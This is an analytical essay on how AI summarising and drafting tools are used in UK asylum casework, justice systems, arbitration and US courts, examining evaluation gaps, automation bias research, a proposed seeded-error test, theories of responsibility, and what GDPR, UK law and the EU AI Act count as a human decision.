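The Home Office fully rolled out the search tool in July 2025, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a campaigning briefing that calls for both tools to be suspended. The department had planned to fully roll out the summariser in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), but that tool became operational only on 27 April.

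The next day, Norris answered a question from a member of Parliament about how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. The search tool has an inbox for reporting errors, and the department was setting out a similar arrangement for the summariser. He did not mention specialists reading each summary first, as they did in the pilot. If that step has ended and the error rate has not improved, about one in eleven summaries now reaches a caseworker with the kind of fault that specialists caught in the pilot.

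Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' outputs against the original material. This is compatible with what Norris said, since caseworkers can be required to read the transcript without having to compare it with the summary. A caseworker who reads the summary first may then read the transcript looking for what she expects to find. The quality checks cover whether she considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim, but a reference to the interview in her decision could be based on either the transcript or the summary.

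An inbox collects only the errors that someone notices. Applicants are well placed to notice others because they know what they said in their interviews, but according to Alsherif and Deen, they are not told about the AI and cannot see or correct the summaries. Outside scrutiny is also limited. In *Asylum*, an answer of 20 April, another Home Office minister, Tapp (2026), could not confirm whether the department would publish its data protection assessments of the tools. The tools are likely to be unlawful, according to Open Rights Group's legal opinion.

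### The Nuffield review of justice tools

The Home Office has published more than most. Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge, identified 45 AI tools in use or in development in or around the UK justice system. Only seven had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation in progress, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. Some may have had internal ones.

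Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, academics carried out another three, and a vendor commissioned the seventh. Developers described 17 of the 45 tools as having a person review the output, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that tested whether such review works. She also found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to triage, advise on or decide in a UK justice setting. In an accompanying policy brief, Sargeant recommends that agencies design and test human oversight as a real safeguard, paying attention to the conditions under which it fails.

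The evidence on public opinion is better. Sargeant describes two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues in which UK adults read about an appeal in the tribunal chamber that hears benefit cases. One had 1,186 participants, some of whom read that AI had summarised the papers for the judge. Of these, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those who read about the usual process. The shares who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision were 7.5% and 33.3% respectively.

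In the other experiment, with 1,242 participants, AI recorded and summarised the hearing. Agreement that the process was fair fell to 14.5%, from 23.3% for the usual process. Oddly, 57.9% considered the usual process fair in the first experiment. The two figures for the usual process may count different levels of agreement or reflect differences in the descriptions, so comparing the groups within each experiment is safer than comparing the experiments.

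None of these people had taken part in a hearing with AI summaries, and their distrust does not show that such summaries make judges' decisions worse. The reaction may also depend on the country and on what the AI does. Flanagan and colleagues surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya and found no significant difference in how legitimate they considered a judge's decision when an AI clerk did the legal analysis instead of a human one. Still, many UK participants doubted whether a judge who works from a summary is properly informed, and the Home Office pilots left a similar question open.

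### What staff can and cannot report

Staff can usually say whether they like a tool and whether it is awkward to use, but they are much less reliable at reporting their own mistakes. In the UK Department for Business and Trade's trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which Sargeant also reviews, 43% of respondents said that they had not identified a hallucination, 22% said that they had, and 11% were unsure. The survey results don't show whether someone in the 43% received no false statements or believed all of them.

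Advisers' confidence is not a reliable guide to the quality of their advice either. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice to the public, uses a tool called Caddy to draft replies for its advisers. Early results from a randomised trial suggest that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they were confident in their advice. The developers have not published the full trial. The more confident advisers may have been giving better advice, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations and sources made people more confident even when the chatbot was wrong.

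Reports of time saved have a similar weakness. The business department's trial found no evidence that the time savings staff reported led to higher productivity. When Hertfordshire Constabulary tried AI-drafted witness statements, the need to check them cancelled out the expected savings. Judged only on time, the police tool would look like a failure and the asylum summariser like a success, although the police may have saved no time precisely because they were checking. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that their managers expected more from them once they had AI transcription, which used up the time it saved. If an agency likewise expects caseworkers to finish each case 23 minutes sooner, those who spend that time checking the summary will fall behind.

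### A test with seeded errors

A direct test would give caseworkers the same files, either alone, with a summary, or with the same summary plus links to the transcript. Software would randomly decide who gets which version. A few summaries would contain a deliberate error, identical with and without links. Beforehand, experienced caseworkers who had seen only the files would agree on the key facts and the right decision.

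The main measure would be the acceptance rate, the share of seeded errors that caseworkers carry into their decisions. Comparing the rate for the plain summary with the rate for the file alone would show how much over-reliance the summary causes, and comparing the plain summary with the linked one would show the effect of the links.

The result would depend on which errors the researchers planted. Suppose the transcript records that the police arrested the claimant twice. If the summary mistakenly gives the number of arrests as one, a link to the right page should expose the mistake. If the summary leaves out the second arrest and links to a page that describes only the first, the link may make the caseworker more confident in an incomplete account. If the summary omits both arrests, it will have no link to them. The researchers should report these kinds of error separately, because a test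 with only the first kind would overstate how much the links help. They could copy realistic errors from the summaries that the Home Office removed from its pilot.

Logs would record which passages each caseworker opened, when, and for how long. They would show which caseworkers never opened the transcript at the relevant point and which read it but still missed the error, as many medical students did in the prescribing experiment. Quicker access to the passage might help the first group but would do little for the second.

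Most of the summaries should be correct, so that the researchers can also measure under-reliance. If a version of the tool made caseworkers distrust every summary, they would catch all the seeded errors but still make worse decisions.

### How many cases the test needs

To compare acceptance rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of erroneous cases needed in each arm, meaning each version of the test, is

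*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which limits the risk of reporting a difference that is due to chance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If caseworkers accept 30% of errors without links and 15% with them, *n* is 7.84 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225, or about 118.

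| Accepted without links | Accepted with links | Erroneous cases in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | about 59 |
| 30% | 15% | about 118 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 82.8% | 76.9% | about 720 |

The last row uses the rates at which participants in Kim and colleagues' study followed wrong answers that came with an explanation, first without sources and then with them. If links help caseworkers only that much, a test with 118 erroneous cases in each arm would probably miss the effect. Researchers who want to assess different kinds of error separately need the numbers of cases in the table for each kind.

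These are only the cases that contain errors. If one file in ten contains an error, each arm needs 1,180 files to include 118 erroneous ones, and the three arms together need 3,540. By comparison, the Home Office logged 334 cases with its summariser. Planting errors in half the files, as in the trials with physicians, would reduce the total to 708 but make the tool unrealistically unreliable.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but a careless caseworker may accept every error she sees. Suppose each person decides 20 files, two of which contain errors, and her results on those two have a correlation of 0.2. Each arm then needs 142 erroneous cases, 20% more than before, which requires 71 caseworkers per arm and 213 across all three. If a file takes about an hour, the test takes 4,260 hours, roughly what the summariser would save over 11,000 cases at 23 minutes each. That is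 a lot for a pilot but may be reasonable for a tool that the department uses nationally. Having each caseworker use all three versions, on different files, would probably require fewer people, because differences in how careful they are would largely cancel out.

### Testing without harming applicants

Closed files are the safest test material because the real decision has already taken effect. The agency can remove names and keep the test decisions out of applicants' records. But caseworkers who know they are in a test may check more than usual, as Kim and colleagues' participants did on video calls. This would make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

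To reduce this problem, the agency could disguise closed files as new cases and add them to the ordinary queue. Caseworkers would agree in advance to receive some test files without knowing which ones. Software would block any letter or request for information on a test file, and the caseworker would learn afterwards which errors she had missed. Real applicants would wait slightly longer because of the extra work, but nobody's claim would depend on a false summary.

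Planting errors in live cases is much harder to defend. Even if a supervisor corrected the summary before the decision went out, the caseworker might remember the false statement, so a colleague who had never seen the summary would have to decide the case again from the full file.

An agency can also learn from the errors its tool makes on its own. After a caseworker has drafted a decision but before the department sends it, specialists could compare a random sample of live summaries with the transcripts. Whenever they found a fault, they would note whether the draft repeated it and hold the letter until a caseworker had reconsidered the claim. If 9% of summaries are still faulty, about 1,300 checks would yield 118 faulty summaries. The checks would measure how often caseworkers accept real errors and would catch some of those errors before they reached an applicant. To compare summaries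 with and without links, the department would also have to give a randomly chosen group of caseworkers a version with links.

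## Whether the person who signs is still responsible

A test with seeded errors can measure how often officers pass on a tool's mistakes, but it can't settle who is responsible for them. "Responsible" can mean at least four things:

- **Authority to decide**: the rules allow this person to grant or refuse the claim.
- **Causal influence**: the outcome would have been different if this person had acted or judged differently.
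- **Answerability**: this person is able, and rightly expected, to give her own reasons for the decision.
- **Liability to blame**: it would be fair to criticise or penalise this person if the decision is wrong.

Influencing a decision, having authority over it, being able to explain it and deserving blame for it often do not go together. A developer who limits a drafting tool to the nine passages that best match its findings may change thousands of outcomes without having authority over any of them. An officer may read a whole file, refuse the claim for good reasons and then learn that a hospital had sent another patient's test results. She can explain her decision fully, and nobody should blame her for it. An officer who signs a pile of drafts unread does deserve blame, largely because she has no reasons of her own to give.

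### The argument that links preserve responsibility

An agency that uses evidence links could defend its officers' signatures like this:

1. The officer may reject the draft.
2. The links give her access to its grounds.
3. She has the time and skill to use them.
4. Her judgement could change the result.
5. So the decision is hers.

Suppose three officers receive the same drafted refusal in the disability case, and all three sign it. Ana agrees without opening anything. Beth opens all 14 links and reads every passage carefully, but the links lead to only one of the five passages in the claimant's favour. Clara reads the whole file before she looks at the draft, gives most weight to one thorough specialist report, and decides to refuse.

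The first premise may be less safe than it looks. All three are allowed to reject the draft, but that permission may mean little if signing takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation to a supervisor. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, makes this point about people who review the output of hiring software. The log records their approval as a human decision whether or not they had a practical alternative. Fear of punishment may add to the pressure. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe a worry among ethicists that officials will follow an algorithm because they expect trouble if they depart from it.

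The premise about access depends on what "its grounds" means. It could mean the passages said to support the refusal, whatever actually led the tool to that conclusion, or all the evidence that bears on the claim. The argument holds only if the officer has access to all the evidence, because the officer's job is to decide the claim, not to assess the tool's draft. Links lead only to the passages the tool selected. Clara had full access through the file, but the links did not give it to Beth, however carefully she read.

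Whether Ana had time to check the draft depends on her workload. At two minutes a link, checking takes 28 minutes. An officer who must finish 30 claims in a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each. If Ana worked under that quota, the third premise is false and much of the fault lies with whoever set the quota. If she had an hour to spare, the fault is mostly hers. Beth had enough time and skill to assess what she saw, but she could not use them to work out what the four unlinked passages contained.

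Ana formed no judgement about the claim, so the result depended on the tool. She would have signed an award if the tool had drafted one. Beth's judgement would have changed the result if the linked passages had been weak. But the passages selected gave her good reason to refuse a claim that she might have granted after reading the whole file. Clara's judgement determined the result, and the draft made no difference.

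Suppose Clara had signed the refusal without reading anything, but would also have refused the claim if she had read the file. An audit comparing her decisions with the ones she would have made alone would find nothing wrong, yet she couldn't say why she refused this claimant. The fact that she would have reached the same decision without the tool is therefore not enough to make it hers. For the same reason, an agency can't show that its officers are answerable by showing that they would have agreed with most of the drafts.

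| | Authority | Her judgement affected the result | Can give her own reasons | Fair to blame if the refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes, if she had time to check |
| Beth | Yes | Partly | Only about what she saw | Not much, unless she had reason to suspect omissions |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she reasoned carelessly |

The four premises describe what an officer is able to do, but the conclusion is about what she did. Opportunity is enough for authority but not for answerability. It is often enough for blame, since we blame people for neglecting a duty they could have performed. Oddly, if all four premises hold, Ana is the easiest of the three to blame, even though she did the least to make the decision.

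A defender could reply that people often adopt other people's reasons. A judge who signs a clerk's draft doesn't have to invent every argument in it. This is a good reply for officers who examine a draft and find it convincing. Beth can make a finding her own by reading the physiotherapist's note and agreeing that it supports the finding, but she can't explain why a consultant's letter she never saw was given no weight. The argument would show that officers are answerable if it also required them to have seen a fair selection of the evidence and formed a view about it, but the links would then be only a small part of what made them answerable.

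### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the human nearest to a failed system, even if that human had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that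 started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Early headlines blamed human error, and so did the presidential commission in the opening pages of its report, although it also found that the problems were systemic.

Beth is in a similar position. She responded sensibly to a screen that showed her the wrong things. If the claimant wins on appeal and the agency disciplines Beth, she has become a moral crumple zone. The term also fits Ana if she had 14 minutes for the claim, but not if she had an hour, because then she had real control and chose not to use it.

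Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the design of the control room and the decisions of managers and regulators. Her concept therefore does not excuse everyone who signs a draft. Applying it means comparing how much control the signer had with how much everyone else had.

Montgomery adds that an institution can blame the software when that suits it better. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, says employers make the hiring decisions. Air Canada argued in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this argument.

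### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave. When a machine learns, its programmer and its user may both fail to meet this condition. Nobody would then deserve the blame for some harms, whereas Elish worries that the blame falls on the wrong person.

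This is partly true in the disability case. No developer chose to leave out those four passages, and Beth couldn't have known about them from the draft. But one-sided selection is a familiar fault, and an agency can find out roughly how common it is, even if it can't predict which claimants it will harm. An agency that never checks is to blame, much like an employer who never checks a new clerk's work. A gap in responsibility remains only for faults that nobody could reasonably have looked for, and even then the agency can be answerable for reopening the claim and putting things right.

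Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), set two conditions for keeping such systems under human control. They wrote mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, but the conditions apply more widely:

- **Tracking**: the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing**: its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

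Beth's office fails the tracking condition in this case because strong evidence for the claimant was in the file but did not affect the outcome. Ana's office could pass both conditions in other cases if its tool responded well to evidence on both sides and a manager understood the tool's error rates and took responsibility for them. Humans would then control the process as a whole, even though Ana read nothing.

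This account of control is attractive when an agency decides thousands of claims, because it doesn't depend on one tired officer catching every error. But it doesn't secure answerability. If the claimant asks why the agency refused her, Ana has no reasons of her own to give, and the manager can only say how often the tool is right, which doesn't explain the decision in the claimant's case.

### Whether links make an unexamined decision look reasoned

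A refusal with ten findings and 14 links looks carefully prepared, whoever did the work. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", present in the workflow but too superficial to protect anyone. Links may make this worse, because a reader who sees a source for each sentence may assume that somebody checked the sentence against it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision setting aside an arbitral award for over-reliance on AI has already raised the question of how anyone could detect such over-reliance when there are no obvious errors.

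However, the links also make a bad refusal easier to challenge and overturn. If the claimant reads that she can stand for long periods and the link opens a note that gives her limit as ten minutes, she has found a ground of appeal in seconds. With an unlinked refusal, she might never learn which note the agency had misread. She also knows her own medical history, so she may notice that the refusal never mentions her consultant.

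This reply is right about correcting errors if the claimant receives the links and can open them. But the links don't restore answerability, because they record the evidence and not anyone's thinking. Relying on them also moves the work of checking from a paid officer to a claimant who may be ill and has already lost the benefit. An agency could partly address this by keeping a second record of which passages the officer opened, what she changed and any view she wrote down before seeing the draft.

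### Which kinds of accountability reduced automation bias

An officer who expects to answer for her decisions may check more carefully. Psychologists have tested this with simulated flights, and the results depended on what people had to answer for.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automated aid were more likely to verify its output and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer could produce the same effect by holding staff accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) compared pilots under different accountability demands and found no significant difference in performance. The benefit appeared only among pilots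 who had internalised a sense of accountability.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to account for other parts of the task, such as tracking a target or responding quickly, did not have the same effect. Perhaps imposed accountability helped students more than professional pilots because the students had little at stake, while the pilots already felt accountable.

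Telling people to verify a computer aid's instructions seems to help less than one might hope. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment in which 144 students, some alone and others in pairs, worked with an aid that gave six wrong instructions.

| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
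| They must verify, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. Students who received it followed fewer wrong instructions, though still more than two in six, and they missed as many events as before. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or giving the student a partner who shared responsibility for monitoring had no effect on either kind of error. In the report's earlier experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). These are again only correlations, but they are consistent with the worry that a tool can weaken a person's sense that the task is their own.

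There has been little research since. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were held accountable. This partly supports the 2000 result, though if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 people.

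Wilkins had 40 people play a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and scored differently, so accountability may work without a supervisor in the room. But they didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and the game didn't test whether people follow wrong advice. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered forecasting experiment due to run until December 2027, tests whether making people accountable for an AI tool's errors changes how much they rely on it.

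These results suggest that an agency should hold officers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. In practice, many offices hold them accountable for the number of claims they finish, which is closer to the kind of accountability that did not help. Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. An appeal that comes several months after the decision does little to meet the first condition. The second isn't met if an officer believes that her manager wants the drafts signed, and she may then put her effort into defending the draft. It might work better to tell officers that, before some letters go out, a colleague with no known view of the claim will ask them for the best evidence against their decision. No experiment described here tested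 this with benefit or asylum officers.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on documents, and only if both parties agree to use it. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the tool first summarises the case, and the parties review and comment on the summary. The arbitrator reads the summary with their comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The tool drafts an award only after this confirmation, and the arbitrator then revises the draft.

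This process satisfies the premises about authority and access better than the disability draft does. The parties know the evidence best, and they have a chance to point out omissions from the summary. A builder who relied on a notice of delay, for example, will probably notice if it is missing. The arbitrator also learns about the dispute before she sees a proposed result. But the draft award can still ignore a notice that the summary mentions. The American Arbitration Association does not show the parties the draft, so they can't object to the omission before the award is final, or tell from the award what the arbitrator changed.

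The association trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analyses. Skitka's evidence suggests that explaining the mistakes reviewers tend to make is more likely to help than only telling them to be thorough. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, quotes the lawyer Omer Er, who thinks the arbitrator's task has changed from deciding a case from scratch to assessing a machine's reasoning. He wants arbitrators to actively edit that reasoning and warns them against passively endorsing it.

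It is hard to tell which they are. The American Arbitration Association reports that disputes in early testing were resolved 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but those figures cover the whole process, not the arbitrator's review alone. Neither its 2025 explanation nor its June 2026 publication, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, gives how long arbitrators spend on a draft, what share of drafts they revise or how often they change who wins.

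A revision rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison. If arbitrators change the result in 2 of every 100 drafts, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be signing whatever they receive. The association could give the same closed files to pairs of arbitrators who work separately without a draft. If the two reach different results in 15 files out of 100, a revision rate of only 2 in 100 would be suspicious. Either the drafts are much closer to each arbitrator's own view than a colleague's decision would be, or the drafts are influencing their decisions. Comparing the drafts with what the same arbitrators decide without them would help to separate these explanations.

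The association says that the arbitrator is ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies. That is reasonable when a finding misstates a contract, since she can open the citation and see the mistake, but less reasonable when the fault is a pattern across cases. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards. If that training biased it towards contractors over property owners, the association could find out far more easily than one arbitrator with one file, because it holds all the drafts and its governance committee oversees the model's outputs. The association should be answerable for that kind of fault even if the arbitrator signs every award. This will matter more as it extends the tool to other kinds of dispute, which it plans to do later in 2026, according to Dechert's *Arbitration*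 (2026).

### The Learned Hand pilots

Two large California courts are testing an AI clerk from Learned Hand, a company that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The company says the tool links everything it writes to source material in the case file.

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
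| Contract | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Research, summaries of motions, draft tentative rulings | Research memos, no tentative rulings |

The Los Angeles court has given two accounts of its pilot. In March 2026, officials said judges had to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). A spokesperson later told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions judges had already decided and was months or years away from implementing it. The contract allows tests on live cases.

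If the court uses the tool only on motions that have already been decided, no judge's responsibility is at risk yet. The court can also compare each draft with the real ruling, which is a sensible test of the tool, but it can't learn how a draft affects a judge who hasn't made up her mind. This effect is the main worry of Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney. He told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has yet to take a position, even when a human clerk writes it. He is most concerned about criminal cases, where the contract permits the tool's use on motions to suppress evidence and on motions by people already convicted. To test whether drafts have this influence, the court would need judges to decide closed motions that are new to them, some with a draft and some without.

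The tool can also use samples of a judge's writing to draft in her style. This may save editing, but it removes one of the few signs a lawyer might use to tell the judge's reasoning from the tool's.

The courts' disclosure rules won't reveal much AI use, because both apply only to documents written entirely by generative AI. A Los Angeles judge who edits every draft as instructed will seldom have to disclose anything, even if she changes only one sentence. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the plaintiffs know about the testing. By contrast, the parties in an AI Arbitrator case know that a tool will draft the award and have agreed to it.

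Los Angeles plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but has not said how it will do this. Riverside has not set criteria for expanding its pilot. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots in May. The published accounts don't include how long judges spend on a draft or how often they reject one.

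Those figures matter most where courts already use the tool in live cases. The Michigan Supreme Court began using it in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases. If a summary leaves out the applicant's best point and the court refuses permission, there may be no later hearing where anyone would notice the omission.

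## What the law counts as a human decision

A claims officer can sign a refusal she had no real part in making, so her signature doesn't settle whether the refusal is legally a human decision. In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. Those rules don't apply if a person genuinely reviews the tool's output. Even then, public bodies often have other duties of human review and transparency, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026).

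### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to health data, which make up most of a disability file.

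Refusing a benefit plainly has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies depends on what "solely" means. Read literally, the word would let any agency avoid the article by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

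The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The decision is then made before anyone at the bank is involved, so the bank's later review doesn't make it human. The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it generally lacked the information. The judgment settles how courts across the EU must read Article 22, but leaves OQ's dispute to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

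How strongly a person must rely on a score remains unclear. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so it did not have to decide what would happen if banks overruled the score in one case out of five.

Suppose the disability claim arises in an EU country. Ana signs the drafted refusal after two minutes without opening any of the evidence. If her colleagues do the same, the draft determines the outcome much as the credit score did, and a court could well treat the draft as the decision. Clara reads the whole file, including the five passages in the claimant's favour, and makes her own decision. But the reasoning in SCHUFA concerns how a score is generally used, so even Clara's claimant might argue that the office's drafts normally determine the result.

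The agency would have two replies. The first is that the court in SCHUFA worried about a gap because three parties were involved. An agency that runs its own tool can explain both the draft and the refusal, so the gap is smaller. This reply is weaker if an outside company produces the drafts and keeps its methods secret.

The agency could also argue that its officers agree with the drafts because the drafts are good. Suppose they sign 970 of 1,000 drafted refusals. If officers working from the files alone would refuse 950 of the same claims, the drafts change few outcomes. If they would refuse only 800, at least 170 refusals depend on the drafts. The acceptance rate is 97% in both cases, so a court would need evidence of what officers decide without the tool to assess the agency's argument.

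### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating things such as a person's health or performance at work. A tool is probably profiling the claimant if it drafts a finding on whether she can work, but probably not if it only retrieves passages from her file. Ministers can also specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

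*Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a more practical test. Involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the tool's output without properly considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count.

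If Ana had an hour to spare, she fits both descriptions, because she could have changed the result but didn't consider whether to. The Act's wording suggests that her refusal of the claim counts as automated, because the Act refers to involvement in taking the decision and she had only an opportunity to be involved. The law firm Stevens & Bolton likewise reads the ICO's latest guidance as ruling out rubber-stamping. If Ana had only 14 minutes for the claim, the case against the agency is stronger, because she had little chance to influence the decision.

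Clara easily passes the UK test. Beth probably does too, because she had authority, opened all 14 links, read carefully and used her judgement on what she saw, although the tool hid four of the five passages in the claimant's favour. The test therefore does little about evidence the tool leaves out, unless a court decides that human involvement can't be meaningful when the tool has chosen the evidence.

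Ana's refusal could be lawful even if it were classified as automated. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the new rules as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The agency would have to tell the claimant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. But much of this relaxation doesn't apply to health data. To make a solely automated decision with such data, an agency needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or contract.

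The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, Ana's refusal would be a human decision because she had that opportunity, even though she ignored it.

The ICO's detailed guidance is not yet final. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) appeared as a draft on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. Employers have already found it difficult to distinguish tools that support human decisions from those that make solely automated ones. Most of the employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated.

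### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't classify decisions as human or automated. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

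The Act lists assessing people's eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not tools that profile people. A developer might claim the exemption for a tool that finds medical passages, but would struggle to claim it for one that drafts a refusal.

Ana could sign in two minutes even if the provider had fully complied and the tool showed its error rates, explained automation bias and made rejecting a draft as easy as accepting it. Clara's careful reading doesn't show that the provider complied, because a good officer can make up for a badly designed tool. Compliance depends on how the tool works, what the agency taught its officers and whether it gave them enough time.

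Telling officers about automation bias will probably help only in part. A similar explanation reduced how often students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. An officer with this training might catch the misreading of the physiotherapist's note but still not look for the four unlinked passages that favour the claimant.

None of this applies to a benefits tool yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefits tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

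### What a log of opened links would prove

The agency would want evidence that its officers' reviews were genuine. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it processes personal data lawfully, so missing evidence would mainly weaken the agency's case. The most important facts are whether the officer could reject the draft without penalty, how long she had to review it, what she read, and whether she weighed what she read. To assess the SCHUFA argument, a court would also need to know how far the drafts determine results across the office.

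A log of opened links is relevant to only one of these facts, and it can be badly misleading about it. Suppose Clara read the file in the agency's ordinary document viewer before opening the draft. The links lead to only 7 of the 12 relevant passages, omitting four that favour the claimant and one that favours refusal.

| Officer | Links opened | Relevant passages read |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
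| Beth | 14 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
| Clara | 0 of 14 | 12 of 12 |

Clara and Ana look the same in the log, and Beth looks the most thorough. A log of every document opened anywhere in the file would fix this. If it showed that Ana opened nothing and signed after two minutes, that would be strong evidence that she did not consider the claim.

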